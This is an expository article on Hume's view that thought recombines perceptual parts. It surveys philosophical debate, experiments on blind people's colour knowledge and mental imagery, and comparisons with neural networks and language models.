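# Is human thought a recombination of perceptual parts? The classic view, the evidence from cognitive science, and the comparison with neural networks

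## What the recombination view claims

According to the recombination view, thinking and imagining consist in separating, altering and joining parts that first came from perception. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) gave the classic statement of this view in the second section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Psychologists have since tested parts of this view in experiments on imagery, invention and concept learning. In related work, computer scientists now study how well neural networks handle familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements.

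Hume argues that the mind's creative power amounts to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing the materials afforded us by the senses and experience". He concludes that thought has narrow limits, although it seems unbounded because we can imagine monsters as easily as ordinary objects and conceive of anything short of an outright contradiction. To think of a golden mountain, we join the ideas of gold and a mountain, both of which we already had. To think of a virtuous horse, we combine virtue, which we know from our own feelings, with the shape of a familiar animal.

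The virtuous horse is the more informative example because virtue can't be seen. Hume counted inward feeling among the sources of material for thought, so "perception" in the recombination view has to cover love, anger and desire as well as colours and sounds. He called all such first-hand experiences impressions, and the fainter thoughts that copy them ideas. Many ideas have parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* uses a Granny Smith apple as an example. The idea of the apple contains ideas of its colour, smell, texture and taste, and the taste may divide again into sweet and tart. Hume held that the dividing stops at simple ideas, each of which copies a matching impression (scholars call this the copy principle). In modern terms, these simple ideas are Hume's primitives, the parts that a theory doesn't divide further.

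### Splitting, deforming and joining

Hume gave different lists of what the imagination does with its materials. The four verbs quoted above include none for taking things apart, but three sections later in the same book, in *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume credits the imagination with "unlimited power of mixing, compounding, separating, and dividing" its ideas. He expresses the same thought in the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of the ideas of the memory and imagination*, he contrasts imagination with memory, which has to keep the order in which things first appeared. For example, I remember the notes of a tune in the order I heard them, but I can imagine the same notes in an order I have never heard.

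The verbs describe three operations. Splitting (separating, dividing) takes a complex idea apart. Deforming (augmenting, diminishing) changes the size or degree of something. Joining (compounding, mixing, transposing) puts parts into a new arrangement. Transposing counts as joining because moving a part means attaching it somewhere else.

Someone who has seen horses, swans and flies can imagine a winged horse the size of a fly. They first split the wings from the swan and the horse from the field it stood in. They then deform both parts, shrinking a 2.4-metre horse by a factor of about 300 to match an 8-millimetre fly, and shrinking the wings to fit the body. Finally, they join the wings to the horse's shoulders. Every part comes from experience, although nobody has experienced the whole animal.

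The example also exposes gaps in Hume's account. The encyclopedia article interprets augmenting as copying part of an idea and adding the copy back, which would make enlargement a kind of joining. This interpretation fits Hume's treatment of the idea of God, which he says we form by extending without limit the goodness and wisdom we find in our own minds, but it fits the tiny horse less well. Removing parts from a horse leaves an incomplete horse, unless the removal somehow thins every region evenly and keeps the proportions.

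The other gap is the instructions for combining the parts. Something has to specify that the wings go on the shoulders and that the shrinking applies to the whole animal. If only the wings were shrunk, the same operations on the same materials would produce a full-sized horse with tiny, useless wings. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Hume took the handling of parts to be a basic function of the mind and left it unexplained. He did say something about which parts tend to come together. *Treatise of Human Nature, Book 1* describes a mild pull between ideas of things that resemble each other, lie close together or stand as cause and effect, which usually guides the imagination but never compels it.

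### Four claims in one

Hume's short statement contains at least four claims:

- Origin: the materials of thought come from the senses and from inward feeling.
- Format: the materials stay perceptual in thought, so that thinking of a mountain involves something like a faint image of one.
- Operations: thinking is a small set of operations on these materials.
- Limit: nobody can think anything that lies outside the combinations those operations can reach.

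Hume accepted all four claims, though he would qualify the one about operations. He observed that we can imagine a man's head on a horse's body but cannot make ourselves believe that such an animal ever lived. For Hume, belief depends on a feeling that accompanies an idea, and we cannot produce that feeling at will by rearranging parts. In his account, splitting, deforming and joining therefore explain what people can conceive, but he needed further principles to explain what they believe.

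Other thinkers accept some of the claims and reject the rest. The clearest case is the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wrote about concepts where Hume wrote about ideas. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines a concept as a recombinable element of deliberate conscious thought: to think that birds fly, a person uses the concepts of birds and flying. Tim Crane's review of *Hume Variations*, Fodor's 2003 book on Hume, quotes Fodor's verdict that Hume "was right about his most fundamental architectural claim", which is that the mind has simple concepts and mechanisms for building complex ones out of them. Fodor rejected the other claims. He held that simple concepts are inborn, and that they work like the words of an inner language, the "language of thought", rather than like images. On this view, what a person can think is still limited, but by the inborn stock of simple concepts rather than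 by what the person has sensed.

A century before Hume, René Descartes had attacked the format claim. He agreed that to imagine a triangle is to see three lines in the mind's eye. But he argued that we picture a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 10,000 as the same blur of many sides, and yet we understand how the figures differ. He concluded that some ideas are purely intellectual and resemble no sensation.

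Modern defenders of concept empiricism take the opposing view that concepts consist of stored perceptual representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* names the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz as theorists who explain thinking by image-like representations that derive from perception. It also notes that any theory that uses images alone faces a standing difficulty, because images do not support logical operations. Negating a picture, for example, does not produce another picture. A drawing of a horse without wings could represent the thought that the horse has no wings, but it could equally well represent the thought that the horse has no saddle.

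Less familiar mixtures of these claims are also coherent. The senses might supply all the material of thought, which the mind then recodes as word-like symbols, discarding the images. In that case the origin claim would be true and the format claim false. Or an infant might be born with an image-like template of a face, which would be perceptual in format without coming from experience. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for another. If people in a laboratory combine parts with ease, that supports the operations claim, but it gives no reason to prefer Hume to Fodor, since both expected people to combine parts.

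### Recombination, composition and binding

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words but describe different events. English speakers tell the events apart by a rule, roughly that the noun before the verb names the biter. Composition is combination by a rule of this sort, so that the parts and their arrangement determine what the whole means or does. Recombination is looser and covers any new arrangement of familiar parts, whether or not a general rule governs the result. A toddler who shuffles word magnets on a refrigerator is recombining words, even though they form a sentence only occasionally and by chance.

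Hume's examples do not settle which of the two he had in mind. He says that we "join" gold and mountain, but the result could be a mountain made of gold, a mountain with gold inside it, or a mountain with a heap of gold beside it. Readers pick the intended one because they know how "golden" modifies a noun. According to the Stanford article, Hume and the other British empiricists accepted composition or something close to it but said little about how the compounding worked. Composition also constrains how a mind can split a whole into parts, because each part must be a meaningful unit. In "John ran and Mary jumped", "John ran" is a meaningful unit and "ran and Mary" is not, although both are parts of the sentence in the ordinary sense.

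Any system that composes parts also needs binding, which means recording which part goes with which. Suppose one card shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle. Both cards have the same features (red, blue, square and circle), so telling them apart requires a record of the pairings. The biting sentences pose the same problem with roles, because a reader must tie the dog to the role of biter in one and victim in the other. The tiny horse also requires binding, because smallness has to attach to the whole animal and not just to its wings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the perceptual system also binds features, such as shape and size when it represents one object as having both, and that it may do this without anything like the logical structure of a sentence.

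Composition would explain two features that many philosophers attribute to human thought. Productivity is the ability to form an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of parts. For example, anyone who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on, up to the limits of memory. Systematicity means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, so anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used both features to argue that there is a language of thought. Productivity is the weaker premise because people only ever have a finite number of thoughts, so a sceptic can dismiss the unlimited ability as an idealisation.

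Systematicity also needs care, because many theorists make free recombination part of the definition of a concept. Shea traces this to Gareth Evans's generality constraint, on which a person who has the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think both that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji. If having a concept requires this ability, no experiment could show that concepts recombine, though experiments can show how far the things people actually use in thinking meet the definition.

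### Neural networks and held-out combinations

A neural network is a computer model made of many simple units, called nodes, joined by weighted connections. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking the analogy with neurons too literally.) Each node multiplies the activity of every node that feeds it by the weight of that connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its own activity. Activity spreads this way from an input, such as the pixels of a picture, to an output, such as a caption. Training usually begins with random weights. A program feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this for a very large number of examples. To test for recombination, researchers leave certain combinations out of the training data. They might train the network on red squares,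 red circles and blue squares, then test it on a blue circle, where only the pairing of colour and shape is new. Handling such cases correctly is called compositional generalisation. This is a harder test than the ordinary kind, in which researchers hold out examples at random and most test items closely resemble items in the training data. But a correct answer about the blue circle does not show how the network reached it, since a blue circle is also fairly similar to a blue square and to a red circle.

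### Inborn concepts and similarity without parts

One group of rival views denies the origin claim. Fodor's version was extreme. According to *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025), it implies that nearly all of the more than 1.4 million entries in the English Wiktionary express inborn concepts, including "carburetor", and that words for future inventions will too. Only obvious constructions such as "purple accordion" might have to be learned. Few researchers followed Fodor that far, but milder versions have active defenders. Laurence and Margolis (2024), in *The Building Blocks of Thought*, argue that many concepts across many domains are either inborn or produced by learning mechanisms that themselves rely on rich inborn structure. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes six inborn systems of core knowledge, and Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism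 debate*, reply that limiting the list to six is too restrictive. All these views are compatible with the idea that people think by combining parts. If anything, these theorists need combination as much as Hume did, to explain how people get from what is inborn to everything else.

The other family disputes the operations claim. Perhaps much of thought relies on similarity to earlier cases, with no separable parts to split or join. Psychologists have developed this idea most fully for classification. On exemplar theories, a person remembers a few instances, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one, and calls a new object a spoon if it is similar enough to them. Prototype theories, which go back to Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s, replace the instances with a set of typical properties. A penguin has enough of these properties to count as a bird, but people classify it more slowly than a typical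 bird. Prototypes are a halfway case because the properties are still parts. Some designers of neural networks have proposed a full rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) counts such models among the alternatives to the language of thought and cites critics who fault theories that lack combinatorial structure. On such a view, the state of someone who imagines a fly-sized winged horse might resemble the states for horses, swans and flies without containing any part that stands for the horse.

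One mind can use both similarity and combination. Shea reports that researchers now largely accept that people classify things using exemplars, prototypes and small causal theories, and may use different ones for the same subject matter on different occasions. Shea separates the concept, which the thinker can combine with others, from the stored information it gives access to. A person could then recognise spoons by their likeness to remembered spoons and still use the concept of a spoon freely, for example to think of a spoon as big as a house.

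## Whether the materials of thought all come from the senses

Hume gave two arguments for the copy principle. The first, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, is that when we analyse any idea, however grand, we always find that its simple parts are copies of earlier sensations or feelings. Anyone who disagrees only has to produce an idea they think has no such source, and Hume would then have to find the matching impression. The second is that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that come from it. Hume says that a person born blind has no idea of colours and a person born deaf has none of sounds, but that they gain these ideas if the sense is restored. Likewise, people with working senses have no idea of sensations they have never had, such as the taste of pineapple.

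The *Treatise* also argues that ideas copy impressions, rather than the reverse. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, Hume observes that simple ideas and simple impressions come in matching pairs, like the red we think of in the dark and the red we see in sunshine. He reasons that so many matches can't be chance, so one member of each pair must cause the other. The impression always comes first, so he concludes that it causes the idea. He points out that we teach a child what scarlet is by showing the child something scarlet, whereas merely thinking of scarlet never makes anyone see it.

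The argument from taking ideas apart is weaker than it looks, because Hume also uses the copy principle to decide what counts as an idea. If nobody can find an impression behind a philosophical term, he takes this to confirm the suspicion that the term means nothing. If a critic offers "substance" as an idea without a matching impression, Hume will therefore reply that no such idea exists, and it is hard to see what counterexample could succeed. The argument from missing senses is riskier for Hume and so more useful, because it implies that blind people will lack certain ideas, and other people can check whether they do.

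### The missing shade of blue

Hume admitted one exception. He described a man who has, over thirty years, seen every colour except one shade of blue. If the man sees all the other blues arranged from darkest to lightest, he will notice a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest do. Hume thought most people would agree that the man could supply the missing shade from his own imagination. He would then have a simple idea without the matching impression. Hume considered the case too unusual to justify changing the general rule.

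One defence of Hume is that the man blends the neighbouring shades. If the blues had lightness values of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 60, he could average 30 and 50, or add the usual step of 10 to 30, and arrive at 40. Hume allowed the imagination to augment and diminish its materials. But Johnson (1984), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra*, replies that this explains the exception without removing it. The man still ends up with a simple idea that he didn't copy from an impression of that shade.

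The rescue would work if the missing shade were a complex idea. Suppose that every shade consists of a hue and a lightness. The man could then take the hue from the other blues and the lightness from some grey he had seen, and join them as we join gold and a mountain. But Hume held that each distinguishable shade is a separate simple idea, since otherwise one could pass by tiny steps from a colour to its opposite without ever meeting a difference. In a note to the *Treatise*, he adds that blue resembles green more than it resembles scarlet, even though none of the three has a part it could share with another. He also denied that we can separate the degree of a quality from the quality itself. Someone who wants the rescue must therefore replace Hume's primitives with dimensions such as hue and lightness. That is reasonable, but nobody ever has a sensation of lightness on its own, so it is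 no longer clear what impression the new primitives copy.

Johnson also doubts that the exception is as singular as Hume thought. Tastes, sounds and temperatures form series too, so a person might reach almost any simple idea from its neighbours. Johnson suggests that we might even continue a series past its end, to sounds that only dogs and bats can hear. This is less convincing, because a missing shade has known shades on both sides, while a sound beyond our hearing has known sounds on only one. Few people would say they can imagine how a bat's call sounds to the bat.

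*Imagining novel colours*, a book chapter on why people can imagine some unseen colours and not others, argues that experience teaches a skill rather than giving the mind material to blend. The skill is the ability to conceive of the space of colours in which new shades would have a place. On this view, a person raised in a black-and-white room cannot imagine red because they have never learned to conceive of that space.

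In *A Test*, Finch (2015) tried to turn Hume's question into an experiment. Finch asked 72 students to work out the mixture of black and white for greys missing from a scale of 236, with gaps of two to ten consecutive shades. Four students succeeded on the hardest version, and all four said they had above-average experience with art. This fits a trained skill, although four is a small number and some may have guessed. The students had also presumably seen plenty of greys before, so the test measured how well they could place a shade on a scale and could not show that anyone had imagined a shade for the first time.

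### Concepts as stored perceptions

Modern concept empiricists agree with Hume that concepts are built from perceptual materials, but they do not require these materials to be conscious images. Barsalou's *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999) describes how a concept such as that of a car might form. A person attends to part of an experience, such as the shape of the wheels, and memory stores a record of the brain activity that went with that part. Over many encounters, records of wheels, doors, engine noise and the feel of the seat build up into an organised store. Barsalou calls this store, together with its capacity to re-create partial experiences of cars, a simulator. When someone thinks about a car, the simulator partly re-enacts the brain states involved in seeing, hearing or driving one.

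Simulators can also combine. A person who has often attended to one thing being higher than another has a simulator for "above", which consists of two empty regions, one higher than the other. Running the simulator for balloons in the upper region and the one for clouds in the lower region produces the thought of a balloon above a cloud. Swapping them uses the same parts to produce the thought of a cloud above a balloon. This partly supplies the instructions for joining ideas that Hume left out, because the spatial relation is itself a stored perception with places to fill.

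Barsalou's theory differs from Hume's on how detailed the stored parts must be. Hume argued that nobody can think of a line without giving it a precise length, since every line we see has one. He explained general thoughts by habit. The word "triangle" brings one particular triangle to mind, and habit prepares us to recall others if we say something that is false of them. In Barsalou's account, attention can leave the length out, so a stored part may be vague in a way that no picture is. Simulators can also run unconsciously, so people who report having no mental images are not an immediate counterexample.

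Prinz's *Furnishing the Mind* (2002) defends the bolder thesis that all human concepts are copies of perceptual representations or combinations of such copies. Prinz also explains what determines what a stored perception represents. Resemblance isn't enough, since a mental image of a dog might resemble a wolf just as well. In Prinz's view, the image represents dogs because dogs reliably activate it and encounters with dogs created it. The representation that comes to mind can change with the task. Someone choosing a pet might remember how a dog looks, while someone lying awake at night might remember its bark.

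Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou (2003) tested a prediction of this theory. When people detect lights and sounds, they respond more slowly after a switch from one sense to another. If thinking about properties re-enacts perception, switching senses in thought should also slow people down. Participants read the name of an object and a property and judged whether the property was true of the object. In the critical trials, they might verify that a blender can be loud just after verifying either that leaves can rustle, which also involves hearing, or that cranberries can be tart, which involves taste. They saw only words, and nobody told them to form images. They responded a few hundredths of a second more slowly after a switch. A second experiment tested whether this happened because properties of the same sense are associated with each other, as "salt" is with "pepper". Pairing strongly associated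 properties did not speed up responses in the same way, which makes that explanation less likely.

Critics objected that theories without perceptual concepts can predict the same result. Machery (2007) pointed out that defenders of non-perceptual concepts have never denied that people use imagery, so finding imagery in some task does not refute them. Non-perceptual theories also differ in their predictions. A theorist can propose that people store the fact "blenders are loud" in a word-like code, filed with other facts about sounds, and expect a delay when people move between files. Another explanation, from Mahon and Caramazza (2008), is that activity may spread from an abstract concept to the perceptual systems connected to it. They compared this to Pavlov's dog, which reliably salivates when it hears the bell, though nobody thinks it recognises the bell by salivating.

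Concept empiricists reply that their theory predicted the delay, while their opponents have to add an assumption to explain it. That is some reason to think their theory is more useful for designing experiments, but it does not show that the delay comes from the concept itself. Showing that would require evidence that people think worse, or differently, when the perceptual system is unavailable.

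There is better evidence that perceptual simulation contributes something to thinking. Shea (2023), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, describes experiments in which people predicted when water would spill from a tipped glass. People who reasoned about it usually got it wrong, whereas people who imagined tipping the glass could get it right. Their perceptual and motor systems evidently held information that they could not state. But Shea holds that the concept starts the simulation, and does not accept Barsalou's claim that the concept consists in it. Shea also points out that some systems that concepts draw on are not tied to any one sense. In rats, for example, each "place cell" in the hippocampus fires when the animal is at a particular location, whether it works out where it is from sights, smells or its own movements in the dark.

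### What people born blind know about appearance

The missing-sense test is more direct. Half a century before the *Treatise*, the English philosopher John Locke had argued that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still wrongly think that yellow was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested a version of this claim on 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people. In one task, participants sorted the names of 30 animals, written in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, then correlated the results between groups. A correlation of 1 would mean that two groups agreed perfectly on which pairs were more alike, and 0 would mean no relation.

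| Sorting the animals by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.35 |
| Habitat | 0.83 |
| Diet | 0.78 |

The habitat and diet figures show that the blind participants had no general trouble with sorting. They also knew a good deal about shape and texture, although only the sighted participants separated the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig from the furrier mammals. When sorting by colour, however, the sighted participants made piles of white, pink, black, grey and other animals, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

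This pattern counts against the idea that blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because they should then have done best on colour. Sighted participants found colour the easiest of the three to put into words, using fewer words and agreeing on them more. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. Such reasoning works well for texture but badly for colour, since nothing about pigs and flamingos suggests that both are pink. Consistent with this account, the blind group's colour piles partly followed biological relatedness (a correlation of 0.21), while the sighted group's did not (0.03).

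Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) disputed part of this reasoning. They analysed large text collections and argued that sighted people's language gives blind people little help with animal colours. Sighted people may rarely mention an animal's colour in conversation, even if they can easily name it when an experimenter asks, because they seldom say what everyone can see. If so, the low figure for colour reflects a shortage of descriptions, and blind people might learn well from descriptions when they get them.

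Blind people do better on questions about how colour works. The National Eye Institute (2021), reporting later research by Bedny's group, says that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, and can apply this reasoning to things they have never heard of. Barratt, who reported on the same research for the British Psychological Society, says that blind people's inferences about entirely new objects closely resemble those of sighted people. Both groups seem to have a simple theory that natural kinds tend to have characteristic colours, while manufactured objects have whatever colour their makers chose. However, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort them into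 groups.

Brain scans suggest that sighted people have two stores of colour knowledge. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared people blind from birth or early life with sighted people as they did tasks about the colours of objects. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe carried information about object colours in both groups, but the visual cortex did so only in the sighted. The temporal lobe store cannot depend on having seen colours, since blind people have it too. The store in the visual cortex looks like the kind Barsalou and Prinz describe.

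Even the second store may depend on language. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system* (2025) reports scans and tests of 33 stroke patients. Patients with more damage to the fibres between a language region and the visual cortex had weaker colour knowledge in the visual cortex and did worse on questions about object colours. Problems with early vision did not explain the result. So the knowledge stored in the visual cortex may not come from vision alone.

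A concept empiricist can reply that blind people hear and touch words, so their knowledge of colour still reaches them through the senses. That is true, but it makes the claim about origins very weak, because nobody thinks we learn facts about the French Revolution in any other way. Hume claimed that an idea copies the impression it comes from, and the sound of the word "red" does not resemble red. A second reply is that blind people's brains may be special. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a 2021 review, notes that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to language and so adds resources for processing it. Blind people may therefore reach the same knowledge by a route that sighted people do not use. This is a good reason for caution about how sighted people think, but colour concepts would still not *require* visual material.

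### Knowing the relations without the looks

Hume could still say that blind people lack the idea he had in mind, which is what red looks like. The experiments don't contradict that, but they show that much of what we ordinarily call understanding colour consists of something else. Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. The *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 survey of research on abstract concepts, describes colour as an abstract idea for a blind person who wants to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers behind the scans of object-colour knowledge, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red "the way you and I learn about quarks".

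The relations between colours do not determine how the colours look. For example, if red, yellow, green and blue are equally spaced around a circle, neighbours are one step apart, and red and green are two steps apart, as are yellow and blue. Swapping yellow and blue leaves every distance the same, so a person who knew only the distances could not tell which arrangement was correct. Real colours are less symmetrical (people can distinguish more shades in some regions than in others), which may rule out the swap. But even if only one arrangement fitted the distances, they would show only where each colour lies relative to the others.

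People can also learn some links between colour and the other senses through language. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. This suggests that seeing colours strengthens the association but isn't necessary for it.

Language models allow a cleaner test of how much text contains, because a model trained only on text has had no sensory input. Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked several of OpenAI's GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensory stimuli. The ratings correlated with human ratings in all six domains tested. For colours they recovered the colour wheel, and for pitch they recovered a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. Training on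 images as well as text did not reliably improve the ratings for vision. The relations between sensations are thus largely available in what people write about them.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting in the other. All three gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Individual sighted people's estimates correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a separate sighted group. Blind people's estimates correlated with that group's at 0.59, and GPT-4's estimates correlated with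 those of blind and sighted individuals at 0.5.

The differences within pairs, such as how many more colours someone gives the fairy tale book than the manual, are more revealing. Blind people's differences correlated with sighted people's (0.51) and with GPT-4's (0.6), but GPT-4's did not correlate reliably with sighted people's (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues infer that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness from language in partly different ways. They suggest that blind people reason from what an object's maker wanted, and their participants did explain their answers this way. One said that colours in a fairy tale book "grab a kid's attention". GPT-4 produced similar explanations, but its answer about manuals referred to the ones "I've seen", so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its estimates. GPT-4 also may not have learned from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues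 describe their version as trained exclusively on text, whereas Marjieh and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a model that had learned from images too.

### Negation, number and cause

Most people perceive colour, but some other concepts, such as negation, seem to have no sensation for anyone to copy. Barsalou proposes that people understand "the horse has no wings" by simulating a winged horse, comparing it with the horse in front of them and registering the mismatch. This avoids the problem that plain pictures have with negation, because the simulation supplies the missing wings.

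The proposal works less well when "no" is part of a longer thought. Someone who thinks "if the horse has no wings, we should bring a ladder" may have no horse to compare with anything, so they need a stored idea of absence that they can use before any comparison. Perhaps they copy it from the inner feeling of a failed match, which Hume would count as an impression. But a horse that unexpectedly has wings also produces a failed match, so the feeling alone does not distinguish absence from presence. Some psychological models of concept learning avoid the problem by treating "not" as a primitive the learner has from the start.

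Large numbers raise a different difficulty, the one behind Descartes's many-sided figures, and here Hume concedes more than his general theory suggests. He says that when we mention a thousand, the mind has "generally no adequate idea of it". We can produce such an idea from our grasp of the decimal system, and Hume says that lacking it never troubles our reasoning. He treats words such as "government" and "negotiation" in the same way. We rarely spell out the simple ideas behind them, yet because custom attaches certain relations to the words, we notice at once the absurdity of saying that the weaker side in a war always resorts to conquest. On this account, a person distinguishes 1,000 from 1,001 by a rule for using numerals. We see and hear numerals, so the senses may still have supplied all the materials, but the understanding lies in the rule, which is not a faint image of anything.

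Hume did offer an impression for the idea of cause. After seeing many stones fall, we expect the next one to fall when someone lets go of it. On Johnson's reading of Hume, the idea comes from an inner impression of constraint that arises from this habit. The necessity we attribute to the stone is thus a copy of something we feel in ourselves. This account satisfies the copy principle, but it has trouble with cases in which people expect one event after another and still deny that the first causes the second. A sailor who sees the barometer drop expects a storm as firmly as anyone expects a stone to fall, but does not believe that the barometer causes the storm and would not try to prevent one by forcing the needle back up.

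## Combining and reinterpreting shapes in mental imagery

Hume also held that people think by splitting, deforming and joining the materials of thought, a claim that doesn't depend on where those materials come from. Psychologists have tested this most directly with mental images of simple shapes, because an experimenter can specify such a shape exactly and the subject can draw it afterwards. Most people can imagine a square and add a diagonal line from the top right corner to the bottom left. It is less obvious whether they can then notice something they didn't knowingly put there, such as the letter Z that the diagonal makes with the top and bottom sides.

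The Z is easy to find on paper because the lines stay the same however we described them while drawing. A mental image might work the same way, or it might only record the instructions ("a square with a diagonal"), in which case there would be no Z to find. Experiments on finding new shapes in mental images therefore test Hume's claim about operations and also bear on his claim that thoughts keep a perceptual format.

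### Hidden parts and reversible figures

In *Structural descriptions and the limitations of visual images*, Reed (1974) showed people a pattern, took it away, and asked whether a second shape had been part of it. One pattern was two overlapping triangles, one pointing up and the other down. People easily recognised a triangle as part of the pattern, but rarely a parallelogram whose sides came from both triangles. In a follow-up experiment, people found such hidden parts much more easily when they could look at the pattern. People seemed able to split the remembered pattern only where they had first divided it, which is a problem for Hume. If the imagination could separate its materials freely, as he thought, the parallelogram should have been as easy to extract as the triangle.

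Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg tested a more drastic change, in which the whole figure takes on a new meaning. They used the duck/rabbit, a line drawing that looks like either a duck's head or a rabbit's, with the duck's beak doubling as the rabbit's ears. *Neither Pictures Nor Propositions* (Reisberg and Chambers, 1986) summarises the results. Fifteen people saw the drawing for five seconds, which is long enough to remember it but usually too short to find both animals. The experimenters then showed them how a similar figure reverses and asked them to find the second animal in their mental image, with hints about where to look. None could, but all 15 found it in their own drawings after they drew the image from memory. Further tests with the duck/rabbit, a see-through cube and a staircase brought the totals to 0 reversals in 55 attempts with mental images and 51 in 55 with drawings.

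The drawings show that people had remembered the lines. Reisberg and Chambers therefore argue that a mental image includes its interpretation. Someone who imagines a duck doesn't have to work out from the lines that it is a duck, just as someone who thinks about tigers doesn't have to find out what the thought is about.

The built-in interpretation seems to include which way is up. In another experiment, 15 people memorised an outline of Texas lying on its side, which was included in a series of abstract shapes. They imagined turning it upright and were told that it resembled a familiar geographic form, but nobody recognised Texas. When 15 people were instead told to think of the left edge as the top, 7 recognised it. Both instructions would produce the same upright map on paper, so a shape turned in imagination apparently keeps its old top, much as a square that we tilt looks like a tilted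 square rather than a diamond.

### Finding an umbrella

In *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) used simpler shapes and had people build the images from spoken instructions. The participants never saw the finished figure, so they couldn't have noticed its second interpretation while looking at it.

In the first experiment, 12 students each imagined six pairs of familiar shapes, such as an X on top of an H, and named any new forms they found. The researchers counted only forms that neither shape already contained. An M counted, because it takes its sides from the H and its middle from the X, but a sideways T did not, because the H already contains one. The students' drawings showed that they had put the shapes together correctly on 68 of 72 trials. They reported 120 geometric forms, such as triangles, and 39 symbolic forms, such as letters, numbers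 and a tilted hourglass. All 12 found at least one geometric form, and 9 found at least one symbolic form. When they looked at their own drawings, they found another 11 geometric and 31 symbolic forms. They had therefore found nearly all the geometric forms they reported, but only a little over half of the symbolic ones, by imagination alone.

The second experiment asked the same students to change the shapes as well as join them, and to say what the whole figure was. In one sequence, they made a heart by imagining the letter B turned 90 degrees to the left, putting a triangle of the same width below it with the point down, and removing the horizontal line. The students built the figure correctly on 43 of 72 trials. On 25 of those they named the intended object, and on another 5 they gave a different answer that also fitted. On the 14 trials where the drawings showed a badly wrong figure,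 nobody named a fitting object, which suggests that the answers came from the finished shape and not from clues in the wording.

A third experiment tested more directly for guessing. Twelve new students heard instructions in three steps and guessed after each step what the figure would become. Nobody was right after the first step. Only 3 of 72 guesses were right after the second, all of them for an hourglass that needed one more turn. The students built two-thirds of the figures correctly and identified just under half of those at the end.

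The best-known figure from this experiment starts with a capital D. Turning it 90 degrees to the left puts the straight side at the bottom and the curve on top, like a dome. Adding a J below gives the dome a hooked stem, and the whole looks like an umbrella, although neither letter does.

People can also combine parts without being told how. When subjects received three randomly chosen lines, geometric forms, letters or numbers and had to combine them into something recognisable, they succeeded on about 40% of trials. Most said they tried arrangements until a pattern emerged. Neither the subjects nor the experimenters could predict more than a few of the results from the parts.

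These results support Hume's claim that we can join imagined parts at will, but people also used abilities that his lists omit. Turning the D changes neither its size nor its parts, so it isn't deforming, splitting or joining. After adding the handle to the dome, the person still has to recognise an umbrella. Hume could explain this recognition by his principle that ideas tend to bring similar ideas to mind. But that explanation only works if the image keeps enough of the shape to resemble an umbrella, and not just the information that it consists of a D and a J.

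### Why umbrellas are easier than ducks

Finke and colleagues accepted that people struggle to reverse the duck/rabbit in imagination. They suggested that this is because turning the duck into a rabbit requires changing which side of the head is the front, as well as what the parts are. The umbrella requires no such change, because the instructions specify which way the D faces and where the J goes. Finke and colleagues proposed that an early, automatic stage of vision determines properties such as front and back, and that mental images may not reach this stage. They attributed Reed's result to the complexity of his patterns, which had up to 16 line segments, while theirs had 4 to 8. In their account, the parts of a complicated image may fade before a person can find a shape that cuts across them.

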